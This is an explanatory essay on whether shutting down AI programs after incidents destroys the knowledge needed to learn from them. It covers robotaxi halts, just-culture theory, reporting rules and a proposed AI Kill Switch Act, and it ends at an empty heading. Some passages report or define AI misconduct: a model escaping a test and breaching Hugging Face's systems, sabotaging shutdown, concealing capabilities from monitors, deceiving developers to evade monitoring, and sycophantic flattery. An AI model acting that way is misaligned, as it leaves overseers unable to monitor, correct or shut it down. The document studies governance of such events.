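# Whether shutting down AI programs after incidents destroys the knowledge needed to learn from them

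## What a shutdown stops and what there is to learn from an incident

When an AI system causes harm, a regulator, a government or the system's owner may stop the program behind it. Uber stopped its self-driving tests after the 2018 death in Tempe, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, grounded its fleet after the October 2023 crash in San Francisco. Uber and General Motors both later gave up the business. Critics argue that such shutdowns destroy the knowledge that would prevent the next incident, because records scatter, engineers leave, and people at other companies learn to keep quiet. Defenders reply that the harm comes from secrecy, and that a company that hides its failures has to stop. Others hold that stopping a system, investigating it and punishing someone for it are separate jobs, and that problems start when one order does all three.

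An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Legal definitions vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act counts a "serious incident" only once harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable general-purpose models, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, whether or not harm follows. A halt is any stop to a system's operation or development, regardless of who orders it or how long it lasts.

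### What there is to stop

A robotaxi program includes cars, software, maps, test operators and recorded data. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Tempe death, gives a detailed public inventory of Uber's program. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and assigns no blame. Uber's test car was a Volvo SUV with one lidar (a laser range-finder), eight radars, eleven cameras and twelve ultrasonic sensors. It ran a numbered software version, and the rest of Uber's Volvo fleet used the same system. A software fault in one car is probably a fault in all of them, which is why halts tend to affect whole fleets. The cars drove themselves only on routes that Uber had already mapped, and the fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A test operator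 sat behind the wheel and tagged odd behavior on a tablet, and the company regularly reviewed stretches of recorded video.

A commercial service needs even more people. Mathews (2024) reported in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that Cruise once had 4,000 employees, and that robotaxi services also rely on scores of contract workers to test cars, deal with damage and help stuck vehicles remotely.

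A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It runs on its developer's servers and consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training on data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the training data, the feedback that people or other models gave during training, and the learning methods as other influences on its behavior. When the model is in use, its behavior also depends on the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and on scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model and tools such as a web browser. A change to any of these parts can change the behavior while the product's name stays the same. Replay, which means running the same system version again under the conditions of an incident to find its cause, therefore requires more than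 a saved copy of the weights. Activity logs record what the system did.

### Kinds of halt, and who orders them

The mildest halt is a partial restriction. The California Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it could now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operating weather. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit and needed the company's consent for anything milder, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the department used the new power in November 2026 to bar Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from operating or testing its cars on California freeways, while still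 allowing them on city streets.

A suspension is a halt that an authority orders and can lift once the company meets its conditions. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the terms for commercial robotaxis. The department must normally give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. The company may then ask for a hearing, which the department must provide within 21 days of the request, though the cars stay off the road in the meantime. A revocation need not be permanent either, because the department must lift it on the same terms as a suspension, once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies.

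Companies can also pause operations themselves. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that Waymo had also temporarily restricted its freeway driving in other markets to "evaluate our performance." That pause was voluntary, but Waymo was under pressure from the California order at the time.

Developers usually shut down a frontier model by withdrawing it, which means they stop offering it to users. A developer can choose to do this, or a government can compel it where the law gives the government power over the model's sale or export. Withdrawal ends new use but does not itself erase anything, so the developer can keep the weights and logs. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, neither the developer nor a government can fully withdraw the model.

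Closure is the permanent end of a program, and it is usually the owner's decision. General Motors, not a regulator, ended Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, and its chief executive cited the "time and expense" of scaling it up. Mathews put the cost to General Motors that year at $1.3 billion, with little revenue in return. A halt cuts a robotaxi business's income much faster than its expenses, so a suspension meant to be temporary can end in closure. It is hard to say how often this happens, because owners also have other reasons to quit.

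### Preventing harm and punishing it

An order that takes cars off the road may aim to prevent further harm, to punish, or both. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, distinguished these aims in an old guide to its enforcement records. It suspended a certificate for a fixed number of days to discipline the holder and deter others, or indefinitely to keep the holder from operating until it showed that it met the standards. It revoked a certificate when it judged the holder no longer qualified. The guide suggests a workable test for any halt, which is punitive if it ends on a set date and preventive if it ends once the operator proves it has made the repair.

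By that test California's orders are preventive. The freeway restriction on Waymo lasts until the company shows that its corrective action works. But the department can act on more mixed grounds. Acting on an imminent hazard is preventive. A suspension for misrepresenting safety information looks like a penalty for lying, and the company will surely see it as one. It is also partly preventive, because a regulator cannot judge how dangerous a company's cars are if it cannot trust what the company says about them.

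Aviation does not entirely separate the two either. Under the FAA's enforcement order (2022), staff must refer intentional or reckless violations to the agency's lawyers, but can resolve many lesser lapses by getting the operator to correct them. They must also refer conduct that poses an unacceptable risk to safety if milder means would not be enough, regardless of the violator's state of mind.

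Whether a halt is preventive or punitive may matter more to the regulator than to the company, which loses the same fares either way if the halt lasts as long. An engineer deciding whether to report a near miss has reason to consider what the report might lead to, whatever the regulator's intent.

### The knowledge at stake

"Knowledge" in this dispute covers three things that a company can lose separately: recorded data, the expertise of staff, and candor.

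Recorded data includes sensor logs, video and software versions. After the Tempe death, Uber gave investigators data on the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads, and played the sensor readings back for them on request. Volvo's factory-fitted modules held between 8 and 15 seconds of data. The crash recorder defined in California's rules covers the 30 seconds before a collision, so much of the rest of the record depends on what the company logs and keeps. Investigators also need less technical records, among which Sidhu and colleagues include design changes made after release, documented safeguards, and the routes by which people approved decisions or raised concerns. A company can lose all this by deleting it, but it also effectively loses data if it keeps the logs but not the software version that produced them, because nobody can then replay the incident.

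Expertise is harder to store. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people hold but have not written down, such as why someone chose a particular braking threshold or which fix the team tried and dropped. Good records do not replace it. Ezell and colleagues recount how OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and found that the model had become overly flattering. Even with its own staff and records, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem. Forming a hypothesis like that takes people who know what the changes were and what each was for.

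Whether expertise is lost depends on where the people go. An engineer who moves to a rival robotaxi company takes expertise from one program to another, and road safety may not suffer. The loss is clearer when a team that understood a system together scatters into unrelated work, or when its members stay but forget what they knew through lack of practice. General Motors' plan for Cruise fell somewhere between these cases, because it brought the technical staff in-house to work on self-driving features for consumer cars.

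Candor is the willingness of staff and companies to report fully what went wrong. It is needed even when logging is automatic. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Candor is lost when people who know of a failure stop reporting it or leave out the part that matters. Outsiders are least able to see this loss, because a drop in reports could mean either that the system is safer or that staff are frightened. Aviation regulators worry enough about losing candor that they give up evidence to protect it. The FAA order bars the use of reports from one of its voluntary safety programs in enforcement unless the case concerns an accident or a criminal offense.

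### What the company knows and what everyone else can use

All of this can survive inside a company and be of no use to anyone outside it. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, and Ezell and colleagues note that they usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although such systems are standard in mature high-risk fields.

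Regulators have had little more information. According to the California Assembly paper, the DMV learned of robotaxis stranded in traffic only from social media and the news. The 2026 rules require companies to report such strandings, along with system failures and miles driven. Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking, which the rules define as a drop in speed of at least 3 meters per second, at a deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. These hard-braking reports are about the closest thing to a near-miss record that the rules require.

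The cause of an incident can still become public after a program is halted. California pulled the permit of another company, Pony.ai, after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding discrepancies. A diagnostic function could misread these as an error in the car's position, shutting down the driving system. Pony.ai corrected the code, and a federal recall report described the cause publicly, so rivals could read it.

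Anyone who claims that a shutdown "destroyed knowledge" needs to say whose knowledge was lost. If a company never shared what it knew, closing it deprives the public of whatever might have come out later, and of the safety its cars would have provided. Rivals and regulators keep what they already knew.

### The disputed chain

The case against punitive shutdowns is a causal argument, and its steps are easier to judge one at a time:

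1. An incident happens, and a regulator, a government or the owner orders a halt.
2. The halt costs the company money and some of its staff their jobs.
3. Records and people disperse.
4. People at other companies see this and report less.
5. The same failure recurs, because those who could have prevented it did not know enough.

Shutdowns are less common than the argument may suggest. By June 2026, according to the California Assembly paper, the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers, while companies had reported 1,352 crashes in the state since 2021. So if fear of a shutdown silences people, it must be because shutdowns are severe rather than frequent.

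Steps 3 and 4 also lead to the same result independently. Dispersal harms learning inside the halted company, while silence harms it everywhere else and could spread even if the halted company kept all its files and engineers. Evidence against one step therefore doesn't count against the other.

The histories of Uber's program after 2018 and Cruise's after 2023 provide evidence about steps 2 and 3. Comparing temporary halts, including those of 2026, with closures helps test whether step 2 leads to step 3 at all, since a company that expects to reopen has good reason to keep its people. Research on reporting and punishment tests step 4. Even the direction of that effect is uncertain, because a halt imposed for concealment might push other companies to report more. Preserving the records and the system version needed to reconstruct an incident would prevent the loss of records in step 3, but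 would do little to preserve expertise. Legal protection for people who disclose failures is meant to prevent step 4.

Step 5 is the hardest to check because someone would have to recognize two events, perhaps at two companies, as the same failure, and then show that better knowledge of the first would have prevented the second. The field has not yet agreed whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem.

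## The view that punishing incidents with shutdowns destroys knowledge

This view comes from safety research in aviation and medicine, above all from the work of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners. They asked what happens when an organization punishes a pilot or a nurse for a mistake. Applying their answer to the shutdown of an AI program takes an extra step, which is the fourth here:

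1. Accidents mostly come from the way a system is set up, and seldom from bad individuals.
2. The people closest to a failure know most about it.
3. They speak only if speaking is safe.
4. A shutdown is the heaviest penalty a program can suffer.
5. So a shutdown silences the best witnesses and scatters them.

### The premises

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasts two ways of explaining an accident. In the person approach, the accident happened because somebody was careless, and the remedy is to discipline, retrain or shame them. The system approach assumes that people will always make errors, so it is more useful to investigate why the defenses against error failed. Reason calls a surgeon's or pilot's slip an active failure. He distinguishes it from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and senior managers introduced earlier, such as understaffing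 or an alarm that nobody trusts. An accident usually happens only when gaps in several layers of defense line up. If a hospital fires whoever made the last slip, the latent conditions remain and the next person makes the same slip. Reason cites a finding that some 90 percent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless.

A driverless car has no driver to make the final error, so nearly every human contribution to its crashes is a latent condition, such as a design choice, a test that nobody ran, or a launch date. That fits Reason's account well, but it creates a difficulty for opponents of shutdowns. If the fault lies in the organization, there is good reason not to fire the engineer, but that doesn't justify leaving the cars on the road, and stopping the organization seems to target the right party. Dekker acknowledged something close to this in PSNet's *In Conversation With…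 Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), where he said that systems thinking had shifted concerns about liability onto the organization.

Dekker (2008) gives a good example of the second premise in *Just culture*. Toward the end of an operation, an anesthetist gave a patient more of a paralyzing drug instead of the drug that reverses it. The two vials lay side by side in a drawer, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. The patient was not harmed. When the anesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and knew the risk, but none had spoken out about it.

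Robotaxis and AI models record far more than an operating theater does, but investigators may still need witnesses, just as airlines wanted to hear from crews even though airliners record a lot. *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter in Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), describes how British Airways scanned its flight recorders for anything outside safe limits, without waiting for a pilot to report it. When an event looked serious enough, a union representative discussed it with the crew and kept their names from management. The crew could explain why they had flown the aircraft the way the recorder showed. At a robotaxi company, engineers and test operators would be the people to ask.

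According to Reason, people keep quiet about incidents because reporting is extra work, they doubt managers will act on a report, they naturally want to forget the whole thing and, above all, they fear reprisals. He quotes two people who helped run aviation reporting programs and warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of useful reports. Dekker adds that threats of prosecution deter people from reporting errors but not from making them. In *Report, Disclose, Protect, Learn*, a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, he recalls overhearing two air traffic controllers discuss an incident at their center. One reminded the other of "Omertà", the mafia's code of silence.

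Fear can reduce recorded data as well as candor. After a 1995 airliner crash in New Zealand, prosecutors won access to the cockpit voice recording for a manslaughter case against the pilots. Dekker reports that other pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their own flights. But the "only" in the third premise is too strong. Reason notes that people also report less when nothing useful seems to come of their reports, and the size of fear's effect has to be measured.

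The fourth premise goes further than Dekker did. He recommended abolishing penalties such as suspending a person after an incident, because they make incidents shameful and people then hide them. There is some support for extending his argument to whole programs. Reason thought that punishing the reckless few reassures everyone else that the organization is fair, whereas a company that closes a program takes the jobs of people who did nothing wrong. A shutdown also tends to come long after the engineering decision behind the incident. Reason's summary of the psychology is that delayed punishment generally doesn't improve behavior, and that it breeds resentment even among people who could have been punished but weren't. These points apply much less to a partial restriction, under which most of the staff keep working.

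Dekker drew a similar conclusion about medicine in his interview, saying that when medical error is treated as something to punish away, "we lose the flow of safety related information; we lose good practitioners." A company that closes an AI program could lose more than a hospital that dismisses a nurse, because the nurse's colleagues stay and still know how the ward works, while the program's staff all leave.

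### Where a just culture draws the line

Both men accept that some unsafe acts should be punished. Reason rejects a "no-blame" culture as neither feasible nor desirable, because a small share of unsafe acts, such as sabotage, drug use or reckless rule-breaking, deserve punishment, and staff would not respect a system that left them unpunished. He argues instead for a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are punished for recklessness and concealment.

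*Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, another chapter of Dekker's book, sets out the three categories of conduct that hospitals and airlines commonly use. An honest mistake is an unintended slip, and it calls for compassion and a review of the conditions that led to it. At-risk behavior is a choice that raises a risk the person either doesn't recognize or wrongly believes is justified, and it calls for coaching or a warning. Recklessness is a conscious decision to take a substantial and unjustified risk, and it leads to discipline, which may include dismissal.

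Suppose, then, that a robotaxi hits a cyclist at night. Three weeks earlier an engineer had changed the software so that it needed more certainty about an obstacle before braking, because passengers were complaining about sudden stops for plastic bags. The change also made the car slower to react to unlit bicycles. Reason offers a decision tree for judging an act like hers, and it runs roughly as follows:

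- Did she intend both the act and the result? She meant to change the setting but not to hit anyone, so this isn't sabotage.
- Was she under the influence of drugs or alcohol? No.
- Did she knowingly break a safety procedure? Suppose the company required simulated night driving before any change to braking, and she skipped it. The next question is whether the procedure was workable. If the simulator had a two-week queue and her manager wanted the release on Friday, Reason would put the violation down to the system. If the test would have taken her an hour, she may have been reckless.
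- If she broke no rule, would a comparable engineer, knowing what she knew at the time, have done the same? This is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. If the answer is yes, she is probably blameless. If it is no, the company may have trained her badly or given her work beyond her experience, in which case the fault is again largely the system's. Failing that, she may have been negligent.

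If she mistyped the setting, she made an honest mistake under Dekker's three categories. If she skipped the test because everyone skipped it and nothing had ever gone wrong, that was at-risk behavior. If she released the change after reading a near-miss report about a car that had failed to detect a cyclist in the dark, she was reckless.

Reason applies the tree to each unsafe act separately, and it makes sense to do the same for what people do after the crash. If a manager cuts that near-miss report from the company's account to the regulator, the engineer's innocence does not excuse him. His case is also easier to judge, because he intended both the cut and its effect.

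Dekker doubts that the line is as firm as it looks here. Words like "reasonable" and "prudent" require judgment, and people who know how a story ended overestimate how much anyone could have foreseen. In the example, the judgment depends largely on whether a two-week queue made the procedure unworkable, and the engineer's teammates and the cyclist's family may well disagree about that. So Dekker cares more about who draws the line than about where it goes, and he wants people who do the work to have a say. In the PSNet interview, he cites Terry von Thaden's study of just culture schemes in American hospitals, in which doctors typically found the outcomes just and nurses typically found them unjust.

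Just culture is a theory of when to punish people, so it gives a regulator a reason not to stop the fleet as punishment, but little help in deciding whether to stop it as a precaution. The braking fault is in every car, and the next cyclist is in the same danger whether the engineer was careless or blameless.

### Who applies the argument to AI

Software engineers adopted the idea before AI policy writers did. DeVita (2023), in *Reckoning With the Harm We Do*, describes the "blameless" post-mortem, in which engineers whose actions contributed to a failure explain what they did, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI the principle that "blame is the enemy of safety" and recommends Dekker's just culture for putting it into practice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also favors investigating failures to improve the system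 over treating individual blame as the main remedy, but warns that a safety culture isn't a component a company can install.

Policy proposals apply the argument to companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends trying out safe harbors, which are legal promises of reduced or no penalty for those who report under set conditions, to encourage candid and early reports. The White House's AI task force adopted similar reasoning in November 2026, a month after it threatened companies that failed to report. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which relies on an unnamed official, the task force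 told federal agencies that their old standards for taking action might discourage information sharing, and urged them to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the strong form of the view, that every shutdown destroys knowledge. These proposals would soften the penalties for what a company discloses, but none would have authorities leave a dangerous system running. GovAI pairs its safe harbors with mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigation of serious incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes federal guidance that developers should preserve evidence, find root causes and strengthen controls before their systems resume operation, which implies that the systems have stopped. There are also clear counterexamples to the strong form, such as Pony.ai,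 whose rounding fault became public after California pulled its permit.

People do defend a weaker claim, that fear of penalties such as shutdowns makes reports less candid. Most of this writing is about AI models, so for robotaxis even the weaker claim has to be inferred largely from the general theory.

### Whether a company behaves like a pilot

The argument is weakest in its evidence, which concerns pilots, nurses and air traffic controllers. A company with lawyers and investors may respond to threats quite differently.

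Threats don't prevent errors such as typing mistakes, because nobody chooses to make them. But companies choose when to launch, how many test operators to hire and how long engineers wait for the simulator. In the cyclist example, somebody presumably decided that a shorter simulator queue wasn't worth the money. The prospect of losing the whole program could plausibly change that decision.

Companies would still have reasons to stay silent about incidents if regulators stopped using shutdowns. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) says that a developer that reports its own incidents looks worse than rivals that don't, and it cannot trust them to do the same. *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, likewise argues that markets punish companies that disclose but not competitors that stay silent. Hoefer observes that a candid report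 could also help a plaintiff or a prosecutor, because it may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew.

Leniency is worth money to a company whether or not anyone learns from it, so some people distrust companies' requests for it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of pairing warnings about their own products with demands for exemption from ordinary law. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to let the government shield AI labs from liability.

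Aviation's protection for people who report incidents is narrower than its admirers sometimes suggest. Under the terms Reason reproduces, the FAA waives penalties for pilots who report to a program run by NASA only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no violation on record in the previous five years, and the pilot files the report within ten days. Neither this waiver nor the FAA's protection for voluntary reports covers accidents or crimes. A robotaxi company that wants similar protection after its car has injured someone is asking for more than pilots get.

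Defenders of the view reasonably reply that staff write a company's reports. An engineer notices an odd log entry, drafts the first account and decides whether to mention last month's near miss. Dekker describes a case from 1999, when a pipeline explosion killed three people near Bellingham, Washington. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry while the NTSB was still investigating. Several of the pipeline company's employees invoked their right not to incriminate themselves and refused to answer the safety investigators as well as the police. A threat to the company alone could affect its staff indirectly, because a manager who fears a shutdown has a motive to discourage emails that might lead to one.

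The reply is more convincing for the first draft than for the last, because lawyers can remove what a brave engineer included. They would do so for fear of lawsuits even if no regulator stopped a fleet. The pipeline workers also had more to fear than most robotaxi engineers, since prosecutors could charge them personally, while an engineer whose program closes may find work at a rival.

If the problem is that employees are afraid to report what they know, the remedy is to protect them, and a regulator can do that while shutting down the program. It could promise the engineer that nobody will punish her for reporting the braking change, and also take the cars off the road. She might still hesitate, because her report could threaten her colleagues' jobs.

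## The view that halts are needed and that secrecy is what destroys knowledge

People who favor halts worry less about frightened engineers than about companies, which may keep a failure secret even when nobody has threatened them. They argue that stopping a system protects people while nobody knows what went wrong, and that the prospect of a halt gives companies a financial reason to spend on safety. They also say that a suspension can bring out information that would otherwise have stayed private, because a company has to explain the failure to get its permit back. And if a company was already keeping its knowledge to itself, they argue, other companies lose no knowledge when it closes.

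### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes Cruise for keeping its fleet on the road after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise's chief executive had called the event extremely rare and pointed to the fleet's overall record. Koopman recommends a "safety stand down" after any major event, in which the company halts its own operations. The argument is strongest in the first few days, because every car runs the same software and the company can't know that a failure is rare until it knows what triggers it.

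A halt can be partial. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi* (2024), Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if its car had waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving again, or if it had carried a safety driver. A regulator could require either measure and let the cars keep running. California's 2026 rules already let the DMV require a company to put staff back in its cars. Koopman also says a major crash should not by itself end the development of the technology.

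A serious objection to stopping a whole fleet is that its passengers may ride with human drivers instead, who may be more dangerous. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports Waymo's figure that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. If that figure is right, a full halt could injure more people than it protects. But a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous in one situation, such as around construction crews. That favors a halt just wide enough to cover the fault. To limit the halt that narrowly, a regulator needs at least a rough idea of the cause, and may not have one in the first week.

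### Making safety worth paying for

Koopman thinks Cruise probably took safety drivers out of its cars too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons. A company that removes safety drivers saves their wages immediately, while much of the harm from a crash falls on whoever the car hits. The possibility of losing the whole fleet's income gives the company a financial reason to keep the drivers longer.

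Fines have less effect than halts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, can fine companies up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false crash reports, according to its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The ceiling for a related series of violations is about $139 million. Cruise cost General Motors many times that in 2024 alone.

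But a threat this large also makes concealment more attractive. Suppose a program is worth $1 billion to its owner. An honest report of a bad crash carries a 10 percent chance of ending the program. Leaving out the worst part carries a 5 percent chance that the regulator finds out and certainly ends the program. Honesty then costs the owner $100 million on average, and concealment $50 million. The regulator can't fix this by punishing the company more harshly for concealment, because it is already taking the whole program. It has to get better at detecting concealment, or make honest reports less likely to end in closure.

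Koopman's reading of the Cruise case suggests that companies may have these odds wrong. He describes a common attitude in the industry that companies shouldn't volunteer anything regulators haven't explicitly asked for. Cruise withheld the dragging from some of its regulators, and Koopman argues that this, more than the crash, was the main reason it had to shut down its operations. If executives elsewhere drew the same conclusion, the suspension should have made them more forthcoming, though one case can't show whether it did.

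### Explaining oneself to get a permit back

The Cruise suspension did bring out information. According to Cruise, after the DMV suspended its permits it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. In January 2024 a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, ordered the company to file the law firm's report. Cruise (2024) then notified the commission that it had made the report public. Koopman, an outside safety researcher, based his second-by-second account of the crash on the two firms' findings, and he cites a separate commentary by Missy Cummings, another specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. Cruise would have had little reason to publish so much if it had kept its permits.

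Koopman also gives reasons to read the disclosure with caution. Both firms treated safety engineering as outside their scope, and the technical report is heavily redacted in places. He recommends assuming that both firms' reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, because the company released them with the stated goal of regaining the trust of regulators and the public.

California has since written this exchange into its rules. A company under a restriction can ask the DMV to lift it by submitting data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies. Waymo must do something like this to return to the freeways, after fixes it made earlier in the year failed to keep its cars out of construction zones. The DMV can also demand information without first imposing a halt. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes "preliminary information notices",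 which require a company to provide information about traffic violations, risky driving and other problems. The California Assembly paper adds that the DMV can act against a company that doesn't answer, so the threat to its permit can help get information without interrupting service. Announcing the rules, DMV director Steve Gordon said they would improve safety and transparency and make companies more accountable.

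### The AI Kill Switch Act

Frontier models have no equivalent of a robotaxi permit, so supporters of halts want Congress to create a power to stop them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to do so in July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two recent events as reasons. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commerce Department had also had to use an export law, which the announcement calls awkward, to get two Anthropic models shut down. Lieu and Moran say the bill would also preserve forensic records "so we actually learn from failures".

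The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, when the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that one of the following had occurred:

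- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator had not intended, and killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from the people or tools monitoring it;
- the system escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

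The company would have 15 days after learning of such an incident to report it. It could ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey an order. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the lower fine could exceed that revenue. In setting a fine, the department would have to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily, which gives companies a small incentive to disclose.

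The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data that a running system records about itself) as evidence, but only after an order. Two weeks could pass before the department hears of an incident, and the bill doesn't require the company to keep records during that time, or when the department decides against an order. It also doesn't mention the system prompt or scaffolding, both of which investigators would probably need for a replay.

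Other developers would learn little from any of this. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic filings from federal, state and local public-records laws. The department would have to report each order to Congress, with the finding behind it, the action ordered and the company's name, but the bill does not require the report to give a cause. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face breach occurred during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) indicates that the bill might therefore not cover one of the two events that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, when Lieu was pressing for a vote before the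 end of the Congress.

### How much companies were sharing

The fourth part of the case depends on the factual claim that companies were sharing little to begin with. That claim can be checked for self-driving cars, because the law specifies what companies must report.

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) says the agency served it on 108 companies and required them to report some crashes within 24 hours. The 2025 amendment ended that deadline (Mayer Brown, 2025). In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let companies develop faster and "spend less time on unnecessary process". The table compares the federal duties on driverless cars with California's.

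| Event | NHTSA order, as amended in 2025 | California DMV rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving a death, a trip to hospital, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag or a tow-away | Report within five days | Same data, in the federal format |
| Lesser crash with property damage | Monthly report, with an exemption for some damage of $1,000 or less | Same data, in the federal format |
| Car stranded in a traffic lane | None | Report |
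| System failure | None | Report |
| Hard braking | None | Report, for test vehicles only |
| Miles driven | None | Report |

The federal duty to report applies if the driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, even if the car helped cause the crash without touching anything. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The company has to mark the exact passages in the narrative and justify the request, which the agency can refuse. An engineer at a rival company would probably want these three items most. The narrative may explain how the car came to hit something, which the rest of the report only records.

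Until 2026, California required crash reports only for cars on testing permits, along with reports of "disengagements", when the system failed or a person had to take over. The new rules drop disengagement reports but extend crash reports to commercial service, and companies will have to keep filing them even if NHTSA ends its own requirement. One weak point is that when police cite a robotaxi for a traffic violation, they don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice. The company has to forward it, normally within 72 hours, and if it fails to, the DMV may never learn of the notice.

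The claim is about half right. Companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the year to June 2026, and outsiders can learn a good deal about how often robotaxis crash and how severe the crashes are. They learn much less about why the crashes happen, and very little about near misses.

Aleksandar Bauranov argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology) that, as a result, the industry keeps repeating the same failures. He notes that Tesla's crash summaries in the federal database are redacted. His best example is a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months after the Cruise crash, then scraped five parked vehicles as it tried to pull over with the barrier hooked onto it. Like the Cruise car, it kept moving after an impact when it should have stayed still.

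This example is awkward for both sides. The suspension had produced a lesson, and the law firm's report on Cruise had been public for months by then, but a similar failure still happened. Bauranov's explanation is that nobody had to act on what Cruise had learned, though one could argue that a barrier and a trapped pedestrian are different problems for a car's sensors. NHTSA can force a recall of vehicles that share a design, whereas the FAA can describe an unsafe condition and make every airline show that it has dealt with the problem. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have that power over robotaxi companies. He also points out that these companies have no confidential, nonpunitive way to report near misses, so some of the secrecy that supporters of halts complain about may come from the fear that their critics describe.

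Even if a company kept its knowledge to itself, "no loss to others" is an overstatement. While the company operates in California, the DMV can demand that knowledge and threaten its permit if it refuses. Once the company closes, the DMV loses that leverage, and the people who could have answered its questions work elsewhere.

### When the company has nothing left to regain

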